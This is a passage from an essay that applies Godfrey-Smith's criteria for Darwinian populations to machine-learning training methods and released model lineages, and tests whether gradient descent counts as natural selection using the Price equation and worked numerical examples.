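| One run of gradient descent | None | No score without offspring | None | Often high | None | No score without offspring |
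| The weights inside one network | None | No score without offspring | High | Often high | None | Low, if it applies at all |
| Evolution strategies | Doubtful | Very weak | Small, but renewed at every step | Often high | High, since scores are relative | High |
| Population-based training | Clear | High | Low to medium | Often high | High | Fairly high |
| Released models | Clear | Probably high for weights | High | Uncertain | Medium | Uncertain |

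### One network and its weights

Of the criteria for a Darwinian population, gradient descent scores highest on smoothness. A small change to a network's weights usually makes a small change to its loss, and gradient descent relies on this because a slope is a good guide only over a short distance. But smoothness isn't enough to make a population, since a single object can cross a smooth landscape as easily as a population can. With one network, there is no variation between individuals and no competition for reproduction. H (the fidelity of heredity) and S (how far differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic character) can't be scored, because both presuppose reproduction.

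Training would not become a Darwinian population if a program saved each step's weights as a new file instead of overwriting the old ones. This would produce thousands of slightly different networks, but each would still have only one successor. Arthur makes a similar point about a lottery ticket whose wrong numbers change until it wins, noting that it doesn't matter whether someone rewrites the old ticket or copies the numbers onto a new one.

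That would change if engineers started several new runs from the most promising files and none from the others. They sometimes return to an earlier file when training goes wrong, which gives that network a second successor, but most of the improvement in an ordinary run happens without this repair.

Treating the weights as the population supplies the missing variation, since a large network has billions of weights with many different values. But the weights don't reproduce, even by Godfrey-Smith's permissive standard, because training changes them in place.

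Even if weights reproduced, S would be low, because a value of 0.5 can be useful at one connection and harmful at another, depending on the weights around it. Queller's proposal to treat single DNA letters as individuals had the same problem. A weight is more like a site in an animal's DNA than an animal. Selection among networks could change which values are common at each connection, as selection among deer changes which letters are common at each site, but that requires more than one network.

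### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s. When engineers train a network this way, they test many slightly different versions of it at each step. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to adjust all the weights of large language models, the networks behind chatbots. The method repeats the following cycle:

1. The program makes a set of trial networks by adding small random amounts to every weight of a central network. The typical size of these amounts is the noise scale.
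2. Each trial network attempts the same tasks and receives a score.
3. The program converts the scores so that above-average networks have positive scores and below-average ones have negative scores.
4. It multiplies each trial network's random changes by its converted score and averages the results. It then moves the central network in the direction of this average.
5. It discards the trial networks and makes new ones around the new center.

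Suppose the central network is the earlier one with a single weight of 1, and the trial networks are its four altered copies, with weights of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. The last two score above average. With Qiu and colleagues' step size of half the noise scale, the central weight moves to about 1.15. None of the trial networks had that weight, and all four are discarded. A method that selected by copying would have kept the networks with weights of 1.1 and 1.4.

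Parents and offspring are hard to identify in evolution strategies. If the central network is the parent, it has many offspring but no rivals, and none of its offspring reproduce. If the trial networks are joint parents of the next center, they all have the same single offspring, and those that score below average make it less like themselves, which is the reverse of heredity. For example, the network with a weight of 0.6 scored badly, so the rule moves the center away from 0.6. Evolution strategies are therefore marginal Darwinian populations at best. They use the trial networks as samples to find which direction improves the score.

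Genetic algorithms copy the best networks and mutate the copies, so these networks have parents and offspring. A large, long-lasting population of them could come close to being a paradigm Darwinian population. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work that applied a mutation-only genetic algorithm to networks with up to about four million weights, far fewer than the billions in a large language model.

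### Results with large language models

Earlier evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more to train networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 trial networks at a time to train seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the method with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies and by at most 21.4 with GRPO.

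Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, also used a population of 30. They tested two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, and GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. Both teams tested the same small Llama model on Countdown. Evolution strategies reached similar accuracy in the two studies, 16.8 and 15.2 percent, but GRPO reached 37.6 percent in the second study and at most 14.5 percent in the first. Much of the advantage that the first study found for evolution strategies on that model may therefore come from how the teams set up GRPO.

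Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) made a third comparison in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks, again with a population of 30. After 300 steps, evolution strategies beat GRPO on every task, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. When they trained the model on the tasks one after another, with 100 steps for each, evolution strategies moved the weights about 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did.

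Hoy and colleagues attribute most of this distance to a random walk. Each trial network has random changes in billions of weights, but few of these changes affect the task, so a high score also promotes many irrelevant changes. This resembles drift in a small population. In their theory, the squared distance of the random walk is inversely proportional to population size, so four times as many trial networks would halve the distance.

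Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced the computation needed for the random changes and trained a small language model from scratch with a much larger population, up to 1,048,576 trial networks per step. The model predicted text slightly better than a network trained by gradient descent on equally large batches of data, but its training took about 180 times as much computing time. The two networks had the same number and width of layers but differed in design.

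On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 percent accuracy with their method and 23 percent with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. Their method also raised the accuracy of a model with 14 billion weights from 13 to 30 percent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. GRPO needed too much memory for them to run the comparison at that size.

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion weights. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, gave models many attempts at each mathematics problem. Models trained by evolution strategies were more likely to solve a problem at least once than models trained by reinforcement learning. On three tests, a model with 7 billion weights lost the ability to solve 106 problems after reinforcement learning but only 24 after evolution strategies.

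This seems to conflict with the finding by Abdi and colleagues that evolution strategies made a model forget more. As training on Countdown continued, the model's ability to complete everyday sentences, an unrelated skill, fell about 10 percent below its best level. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes such losses mainly to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples, and finds that large changes to the weights don't necessarily cause forgetting. Which method causes less forgetting therefore depends on the skill tested and the training settings.

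The wider range of answers that Hayes and colleagues found is not variation in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because one network produces all of them. A larger population does not make the method more Darwinian either. A million trial networks give a better estimate of the uphill direction than 30 do, but the program still averages and discards them.

### Population-based training

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, copies networks. Several networks train at the same time, each by gradient descent with its own settings, such as the learning rate. From time to time, the program replaces a weak network's weights with a copy of a stronger network's weights and slightly changes the weak network's settings. DeepMind used the method to train programs that reached human-level play in a version of the video game Quake III and grandmaster level in StarCraft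 II.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied a version of it to eight copies of a language model with 4 or 9 billion weights. Each copy, or learner, trains by reinforcement learning and periodically takes a test. The program then compares it with the others at the same amount of training time:

- A learner that is doing well enough continues unchanged.
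- A learner in the bottom quarter that is moderately behind the best one keeps its weights, but the program randomly changes some of its settings.
- A learner in the bottom quarter that is far behind copies the weights of a donor, which the program picks at random from the current leaders and the best earlier versions. It takes each setting from the donor or from itself with equal probability, and the program then mutates the settings.

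If learner 3 copies learner 5, learner 5 has two successors and the old learner 3 has none, so the networks differ in reproduction. The copy starts with the donor's exact weights, so heredity is high. Competition is strong because there are only eight places and each new copy takes one from another learner. Since earlier versions can be donors, a network can reproduce even after later versions have replaced it in its own line, as a plant can through seeds that have lain dormant for years.

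Success depends mostly on a learner's weights and settings, but the tests are small and luck affects the scores. Xu and colleagues therefore replace a learner only when the gap in scores is large, which also protects variation. Variation is still limited because all eight learners descend from one model, and frequent copying would reduce it further.

The method helped most when the initial settings were bad. On a collection of logic puzzles, eight independent learners with poor settings averaged 40.9 percent near the end of training. Copying alone raised the average to 70.1 percent, and copying with mutation of the settings raised it to 76.4 percent. With carefully chosen settings, the independent learners averaged 75.4 percent, and copying with mutation added only about two points.

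Xu and colleagues also tested whether the gains came only from finding better settings. On another set of tasks, they combined the final population's settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new, independent learners with it. These learners did better than those with the original settings but worse than the population had. The search had also changed settings over time. In the puzzle experiment, for example, the learning rate rose early and later fell.

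Selection can therefore help to explain how a useful sequence of settings arose and why some networks replaced others. It explains much less about how the networks learned to solve puzzles, because gradient descent produced most of that skill during each network's own training. The networks form a real Darwinian population, but selection contributes much less to their skill than it does to the evolution of an eye.

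### Family trees of released models

People also copy models after training. A developer can download a finished model, fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose) and release the result for others to modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced this kind of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models.

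One family began with a language model from IBM and contained 147 models over five generations. Five of the original's 18 children were fine-tuned versions and the other 13 were compressed ones. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, so the models differed in how much they reproduced.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a family tree in which each child's training begins from its parent's weights, which links the child directly to one parent. Developers also merge two or more models into one. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction and found that it is much rarer.

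Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' documentation and their listed traits, such as license, language and task. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parents. Random mutation would usually have the opposite effect. If one random trait out of a hundred changes in each of two children, each child differs from the parent in one trait, but the children usually differ from each other in two. If the same change occurs in both, such as the loss of support for French, they are identical to each other but still differ from the parent.

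The changes tended to go in the same direction. Licenses differed in about 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and the child's license was usually less restrictive. Models also moved from supporting many languages toward supporting only English.

These trends don't by themselves show selection. If every developer who fine-tunes a model drops French, support for French will fade even if all models have the same number of children. Selection would require English-only models to have more children because of their language. Comparing parents with their own children can't show this. The listed traits are also an imperfect guide to heredity, because a developer can change a license without touching the weights, or retrain the weights heavily and leave the description unchanged.

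S is uncertain for a similar reason. Developers may build on a model because its weights make it capable, or because a well-known company released it. Capability is intrinsic to the model, but the company's fame is extrinsic, like a possum's good location.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

Fine-tuned models pass on what they learned, a form of inheritance that Darwinian theories normally exclude. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to separate three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In the model, each generation faces one of two conditions, and individuals reproduce only if they chose the action that suits it. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches the probability of the condition it suits.

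At the start, a few individuals have the best behavior for the new environment and the rest have the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, both behaviors stay fixed and the better one spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the best behavior in each generation and passing on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, this lineage also produces several variants of itself before learning, and an evaluator picks the best. The agent decides how many variants to try.

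Suppose the probability of one condition rises from 50 to 80 percent. Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that the growth lost to poor adaptation eventually shrinks by about 32 percent per generation under selection alone. If learning closes a fifth of the gap in each generation, the loss shrinks by 36 percent. If learning closes only a tenth, the loss shrinks by 19 percent, slower than under selection alone, because learning makes the lineages more alike and leaves selection less to act on. Adding search always speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Even on the easiest problems, ten variants add only about three times as much to the long-run rate as one.

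The comparison is somewhat unfair to Darwinian evolution, because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation. Their Darwinian population can only change how common two existing behaviors are, so it can't adapt if nobody starts with the better behavior. But they assume that learning and search always move toward the best behavior. The model therefore shows how much guided variation can help if the guidance is good, but not how a system would get good guidance. If the evaluator has the wrong target, more search brings the lineage to the wrong behavior sooner.

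The three mechanisms still help sort the cases. A run of gradient descent corresponds to the learning step, with no competing lineages. Population-based training is Lamarckian in the sense that it combines learning with selection. Although agent-directed search involves deliberate planning, it is closer to Godfrey-Smith's account than evolution strategies are, because the chosen variant becomes the parent of the next set.

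### Is this scaffolded reproduction?

Models can't copy their own files without a computer, and in most of these cases a person or a training program determines which ones to copy. Models are therefore what Godfrey-Smith calls scaffolded reproducers, which depend on outside machinery to reproduce. HIV also depends on outside machinery, that of its host's cells, and this doesn't make either one a weaker example of a Darwinian population.

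Models spread more like Red Delicious apple trees than like HIV. Growers choose and propagate the trees, and most models spread because people find them useful, whereas HIV's genes direct the cell to make more viruses. An exact copy of a model adds no variation, just as a cutting from an apple tree adds almost none. A company may run thousands of identical copies, but most of them leave no descendants, like most cells in a body. A line of models evolves further only when someone modifies a copy and others build on the result.

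A single training run and its weights do not count as a Darwinian population at all because they fail the requirement of reproduction, and the same requirement makes evolution strategies only a marginal case. Population-based training and released models both fall between the marginal and paradigm cases. With eight closely related learners and a few days of training, population-based training has too little variation and too few generations for selection to build much. A larger population that lasted longer could come close to a paradigm case.

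Released models vary far more than networks in training, but how closely they resemble a clear case of a Darwinian population depends on S, the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic features. Selection among released models can accumulate improvements over many generations if developers mostly choose models for what their weights can do. If developers mostly follow well-known names, selection will explain which model families are large but little about what the models in them can do.

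## If the equations match, is gradient descent selection?

Gradient descent is not selection, even if the equations match. Selection can change a population only while its members differ, whereas gradient descent can improve a single network or a thousand identical ones. The best reason to think otherwise is that the average of a population under selection can follow almost the same path as a network trained by gradient descent. Biologists and physicists have proved several versions of this match.

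### The Price equation

The match starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970, which describes how the average of any trait changes in any group. Let *z* be the trait, such as the weight of a network that has only one weight. Let *w* be a member's relative fitness, which is the number of successors it leaves divided by the average number. Let *Δz* be the average value of a member's successors minus the member's own value. Then:

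*change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)*

*Cov(w, z)*, which biologists call the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if members with higher trait values tend to leave more successors. *E(w Δz)*, the transmission term, is the change in the trait from each original member to its successors, weighted by the member's fitness and averaged (*E*) over the original members.

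The equation follows from the definitions alone. The new average is *E(w(z + Δz))*, because each member is weighted by its relative number of successors, *w*. Subtracting the old average, *E(z)*, leaves *E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz)*. Because *w* averages 1, *E(wz) − E(z)* is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

The four copies of the one-weight network from earlier have weights of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. If the computer deletes the two worst and copies each of the others once, the relative fitnesses are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The covariance is (2 × 1.1 + 2 × 1.4) / 4 − 1 = 0.25. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero, and the selection term accounts for the whole rise in the average from 1 to 1.25. In the earlier example of two large and two small individuals, if large counts as 1 and small as 0, the selection term is 0.25 and the transmission term is −0.25. The terms cancel, so the average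 size stays the same.

Sober's two explanations of a classroom full of good readers also correspond to the two terms. An admission test doesn't change any child, so it works through the covariance between reading ability and admission, while teaching changes the children without removing any, so it works entirely through transmission. Drift also contributes to the covariance, as when a gale happens to kill more dark moths than pale ones, so the covariance is not a perfect sign of selection.

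### How a population takes a gradient step

To get a gradient step from the Price equation, suppose that successors on average have the same value as their parents, so that the transmission term is zero. The covariance always equals the variance of *z* (the average squared distance from the mean) times the slope of the straight line that best predicts *w* from *z*. In a population with little variation, all the members lie close to the average, where the curve of fitness is almost straight. That slope is then about the slope of fitness at the average divided by the fitness there, which is the slope of the logarithm of fitness. Therefore:

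*change in the average of z ≈ variance of z × slope of log fitness*

Gradient descent changes a weight by the learning rate times the downward slope of the loss. If log fitness is minus the loss, this rule has the same form as the selection equation, with the variance in place of the learning rate.

For example, suppose the best weight is 3, and a network with weight *z* has a loss of (*z* − 3)² / 2 and a fitness of exp(−loss). A very large population of networks has normally distributed weights with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The slope of log fitness at 1 is 3 − 1 = 2, so the approximation gives a new mean of 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.02.

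The new mean can also be calculated exactly. The fitness curve is itself bell-shaped, centered at 3 with a variance of 1. Multiplying the two curves gives a third bell curve, whose mean is an average of 1 and 3. The 1 counts 100 times as much as the 3 because its curve has a variance of 0.01 rather than 1, so the new mean is (100 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 101 = 103/101, or about 1.0198. Gradient descent from a weight of 1 with a learning rate of 0.01 gives 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.02, a difference of only about 0.0002.

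### The case for yes

One argument for counting gradient descent as selection is that a general account should ignore what a process is made of and keep its form. Hull and colleagues ignored the differences between deer and B cells because the same process occurs in both. *Direct From Darwin* holds that evolution does not depend on any particular material and occurs wherever there is inheritance, variation and unequal reproduction, expansion or persistence. If a population's average and a network's weight obey the same equation, whether there are many individuals or only one might be another detail to ignore.

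The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank takes this idea furthest in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). Frank writes natural selection and most training methods in one form, *change = metric × force + bias + noise*. The force is the slope of performance. The metric stretches or shrinks the step in each direction. The bias covers other steady influences, such as momentum from earlier steps. In natural selection, the metric is the set of variances and covariances among the traits, while in gradient descent it is the learning rate. In Newton's method, which takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly, the metric is the inverse of the curvature.

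Frank argues that these quantities are enough to calculate where the average will go next, even without knowing how many members have each value. A law derived from populations can therefore describe a single network too. This is correct, and it explains why methods from different fields so often resemble each other. But Frank also calls the law "simply a notational partition of change", so showing that a process fits it does not reveal what produces the change.

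Another of Frank's suggestions might supply a population. Training a network on random samples of data makes its weights wander around the path they would otherwise have taken. Over time the network visits many nearby sets of weights, much as a population contains many variants at once. But each set has exactly one successor, so they all have a relative fitness of 1, and the selection term is zero however far the network wanders. This is Pepper and Knudsen's objection to lever presses, expressed in numbers.

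### Random mutations that follow the gradient

A theorem about mutation seems to offer stronger support. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derive gradient descent from random changes to a network. At each step, their procedure adds a small random amount to every weight. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by *ΔU*, it keeps the change with probability exp(−*β ΔU*), which is lower for larger *β*, and otherwise restores the old weights.

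Whitelam and colleagues proved that with very small mutations, the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent with a learning rate of *β × mutation variance / 2*. If *β* is infinite, the computer rejects every mutation that increases the loss, and the procedure becomes random hill climbing. The average then moves in the same direction as gradient descent, but its speed does not depend on how steep the slope is.

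They checked the result by training networks to reproduce a wave-shaped curve. The larger network had eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers. Single runs with mutation gave results on either side of gradient descent's, but the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent had produced. The two methods no longer matched when the mutations were too large.

This explains why a method that never calculates a slope can train a network as if it did. But the theorem describes only the network's average movement, not the process that produces it. The learning rate in the theorem also depends on the mutation variance. In the example above, with a *β* of 1 and a mutation variance of 0.01, the formula predicts an average move of 0.01 per trial from a weight of 1. With a quarter of the variance, the predicted move is a quarter as long, and without mutation the network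 never moves.

The theorem also involves no population. Whitelam and colleagues point out that a single network is enough. They adapted their proof from 1990s work on particles that a force pulls downhill while random jolts move them about. *Direct From Darwin* objects that the rule for accepting mutations comes from physics, with *β* as an inverse temperature, so biologists can learn little about evolution from it. The objection is fair, and it also weakens the case for calling gradient descent selection, because if sharing an equation with this procedure were enough, the motion of a particle would be selection as well.

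### What the biological derivations assume

In *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) start with a population instead and show that selection moves it along the natural gradient, a version of the gradient that measures a step by how much it changes the distribution of variants rather than by ordinary distance. If the traits are normally distributed, their mean changes at a rate equal to the covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances) times the slope of average fitness.

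The derivation assumes an infinitely large population in which each variant has a fixed fitness, with no mutation or drift. Under these assumptions, selection uses up the variation it depends on. In the worked example, the variance falls from 1/100 to 1/101 in the first round and to 1/102 in the second. A learning rate shrinks like this only if an engineer chooses to make it shrink.

Otwinowski and LaMont also built an algorithm that compensates for this loss by recombining variants and holding diversity at a chosen level. They tested it on a smooth, five-dimensional landscape with a single peak. The population reached the peak when diversity was high enough, but could get stuck elsewhere when it was too low. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate would reach the peak, because a single network has a slope to follow everywhere below it.

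*Direct From Darwin* adds mutation and drift back. It assumes asexual reproduction, fitness that does not depend on how common each variant is, and traits with a narrow normal distribution. Mutation keeps widening the distribution, so the method repeatedly picks a narrower group at random and follows its descendants. Because the pick is random, the group's average jumps a little each time, which adds drift to the equation.

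The variance of the jumps must approximately equal the mutation variance minus the increase in the group's variance. Suppose mutation adds a variance of 0.0001 per generation. Holding the group's variance, and therefore the learning rate, at 0.01 requires noise with a variance of 0.0001. Cutting the learning rate to 0.009 in one step requires noise with a variance of 0.0011. The learning rate cannot rise by more than 0.0001 in one step, because noise cannot have a negative variance. *Direct From Darwin* accepts many standard training methods as simulations of evolution only if they include the right noise. Adam, one of the most widely used methods, also needs another change, because its momentum can keep moving the weights even where the slope is zero and selection would have nothing to favor.

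By this standard, ordinary gradient descent does not even simulate evolution accurately, because engineers set learning rates without adding matching noise. With that noise, the program would calculate how the average of an imagined group of organisms changes. But a program can simulate selection correctly without the only network it contains undergoing selection, just as a statistician can calculate a country's average age next year without any births taking place inside the computer.

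### When the variation is gone

The two readings of the match imply different things about a population without variation. If the shared equation captures what selection is, gradient descent and selection should depend on variation in the same way. If it only describes a path that different mechanisms can produce, making the networks identical should stop selection but not affect gradient descent.

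The table continues the worked example under four conditions. It shows the single weight under gradient descent and the average weight under selection, in a population large enough that drift can be ignored.

| Process | After 1 round | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.27 | 3.00 |
| Selection, with mutation keeping the variance at 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.26 | 3.00 |
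| Selection, starting variance 0.01, no mutation | 1.02 | 2.00 | 2.82 |
| Selection among identical networks, no mutation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When mutation renews the variation, selection keeps pace with gradient descent almost perfectly. Without mutation, selection falls behind. If the networks also start out identical, it makes no progress, because they all have the same loss and any differences in how many copies they leave can't improve the average.

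Engineers in effect run this test whenever they train identical copies of a network on many chips. The covariance between weights and copying is exactly zero, yet every copy improves. The selection term is also zero for a single network, because relative fitness can't vary when there is only one. The whole change from 1 to 1.02 is in the transmission term.

The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen reported the same limit in biology in 1903. He found that choosing the heaviest or the lightest beans had no effect on the next generation's average weight if the beans all descended from one self-fertilizing plant. The beans still differed in weight, but those differences were not heritable. Arthur gives an equation with the same consequence for a population of finches with long or short beaks. If the long-beaked share is *p* and their advantage is a small number *s*, the share grows at a rate of about *s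 × p × (1 − p)*. The product *p × (1 − p)* is the variance of a trait that is either present or absent. Growth is fastest when half the finches have long beaks and stops when all or none of them do.

Mutation can restart the process, but only after a delay. In *Direct From Darwin*, a lineage that begins with one individual has the same average in the next generation, because selection has no differences to act on. If mutation adds a variance of 0.01 per generation in the worked example, the average stays at 1 for one generation, then rises to 1.02 and then to about 1.06, speeding up as variation accumulates. Gradient descent reaches 1.02 on its first step.

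### Can the learning rate stand in for variance?

The variance corresponds to the learning rate, and gradient descent also stops if the learning rate is zero, so someone who thinks gradient descent is selection could call this test unfair. But the variance is how much the members of a population differ, and a biologist could measure it before any selection took place. The learning rate is a setting in a program, and it can be 0.01 whether there is one network or a thousand.

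Frank draws much the same distinction. In biology, natural processes determine the metric, whereas the designer of an algorithm chooses it. If the population does not vary in the direction that would improve it most, selection cannot move it that way, but a designer can choose a metric that allows the move. Suppose the networks in a population each have two weights, which both average 1 and would both be best at 3. If the networks differ only in the first weight, selection moves the averages to about 1.02 and 1. Gradient descent on a network with both weights at 1 moves both to 1.02.

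Selection also differs from gradient descent when traits covary. If fast deer also tend to have long ears, wolves that catch slow deer will make long ears more common, even if ear length has no effect on survival. Plain gradient descent leaves a weight unchanged if adjusting it would not affect the loss.

Selection needs some variation, because no strength of selection can favor one of several identical networks. The defender might still argue from continuity that drawing the line at zero is arbitrary, since populations with variances of 0.01 and 0.0001 both undergo selection. Stronger selection can indeed make up for less variation. If the variance is 0.0001 and fitness is exp(−100 × loss), the mean again moves from 1 to exactly 103/101. The same adjustment works for any variance above zero, but not at zero.

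Frank derives the single-network case by letting the variance shrink and then replacing the covariances with a different metric. The replacement is mathematically valid and preserves the form of the equation. But the covariances were the terms that described differences among members of a population, so without them the equation no longer requires selection.

### When the slope is gone

The opposite test, which removes the slope and keeps the variation, also separates the two processes. Gradient descent never moves the earlier network whose output is its input multiplied by two weights, both zero. In a population of these networks with weights scattered around zero, some have two positive weights or two negative ones. If the input and the right output are both 1, these networks have outputs slightly above zero and therefore lower losses. If they leave more copies, they become more common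 and the population improves, even though each weight may still average zero.

*Direct From Darwin* describes a similar case, a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors and drops to almost nothing at the walls. A single point in a corridor has no slope to follow. A population can still get out, because mutation spreads its members along the corridors, the walls remove those that stray, and eventually some reach the exit. The small-variance approximation leaves this out because it assumes that all members are close enough together to face the same slope.

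### What else fits the equation

The equation also fits processes that hardly anyone would call selection. Frank shows that Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, has the same form. Hypotheses take the place of variants, and each gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the evidence. The worked example can also be read as a measurement problem. Suppose someone estimates that a rod is 1 meter long, with a variance of 0.01, and then gets a reading of 3 meters from a poor instrument whose errors have a variance of 1. The revised estimate should be 103/101 meters, although nothing has reproduced.

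A defender of an account based only on the form of the equation could accept that weighing evidence is a kind of selection, since it involves rival hypotheses. It is harder to accept that a ball sinking through thick honey is selection, since it involves no rivals, but the account cannot exclude it.

The results therefore suggest that the equation describes a path and not the mechanism behind it. Anything that depends only on the path, such as how fast the average approaches its target, carries over from one field to another, but predictions about what would happen with fewer variants, or none, do not.

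The Price equation is most useful for training methods that combine selection with gradient descent. In population-based training, copying the better networks contributes to the selection term and gradient descent contributes to the transmission term. If the computer copies the two better networks in the group of four, the average weight rises from 1 to 1.25. If each network then takes a thousand steps of gradient descent on the loss in the worked example, with a learning rate of 0.01, all the weights move very close to 3. Copying has then contributed 0.25 to the increase in the average weight, and gradient descent about 1.75.
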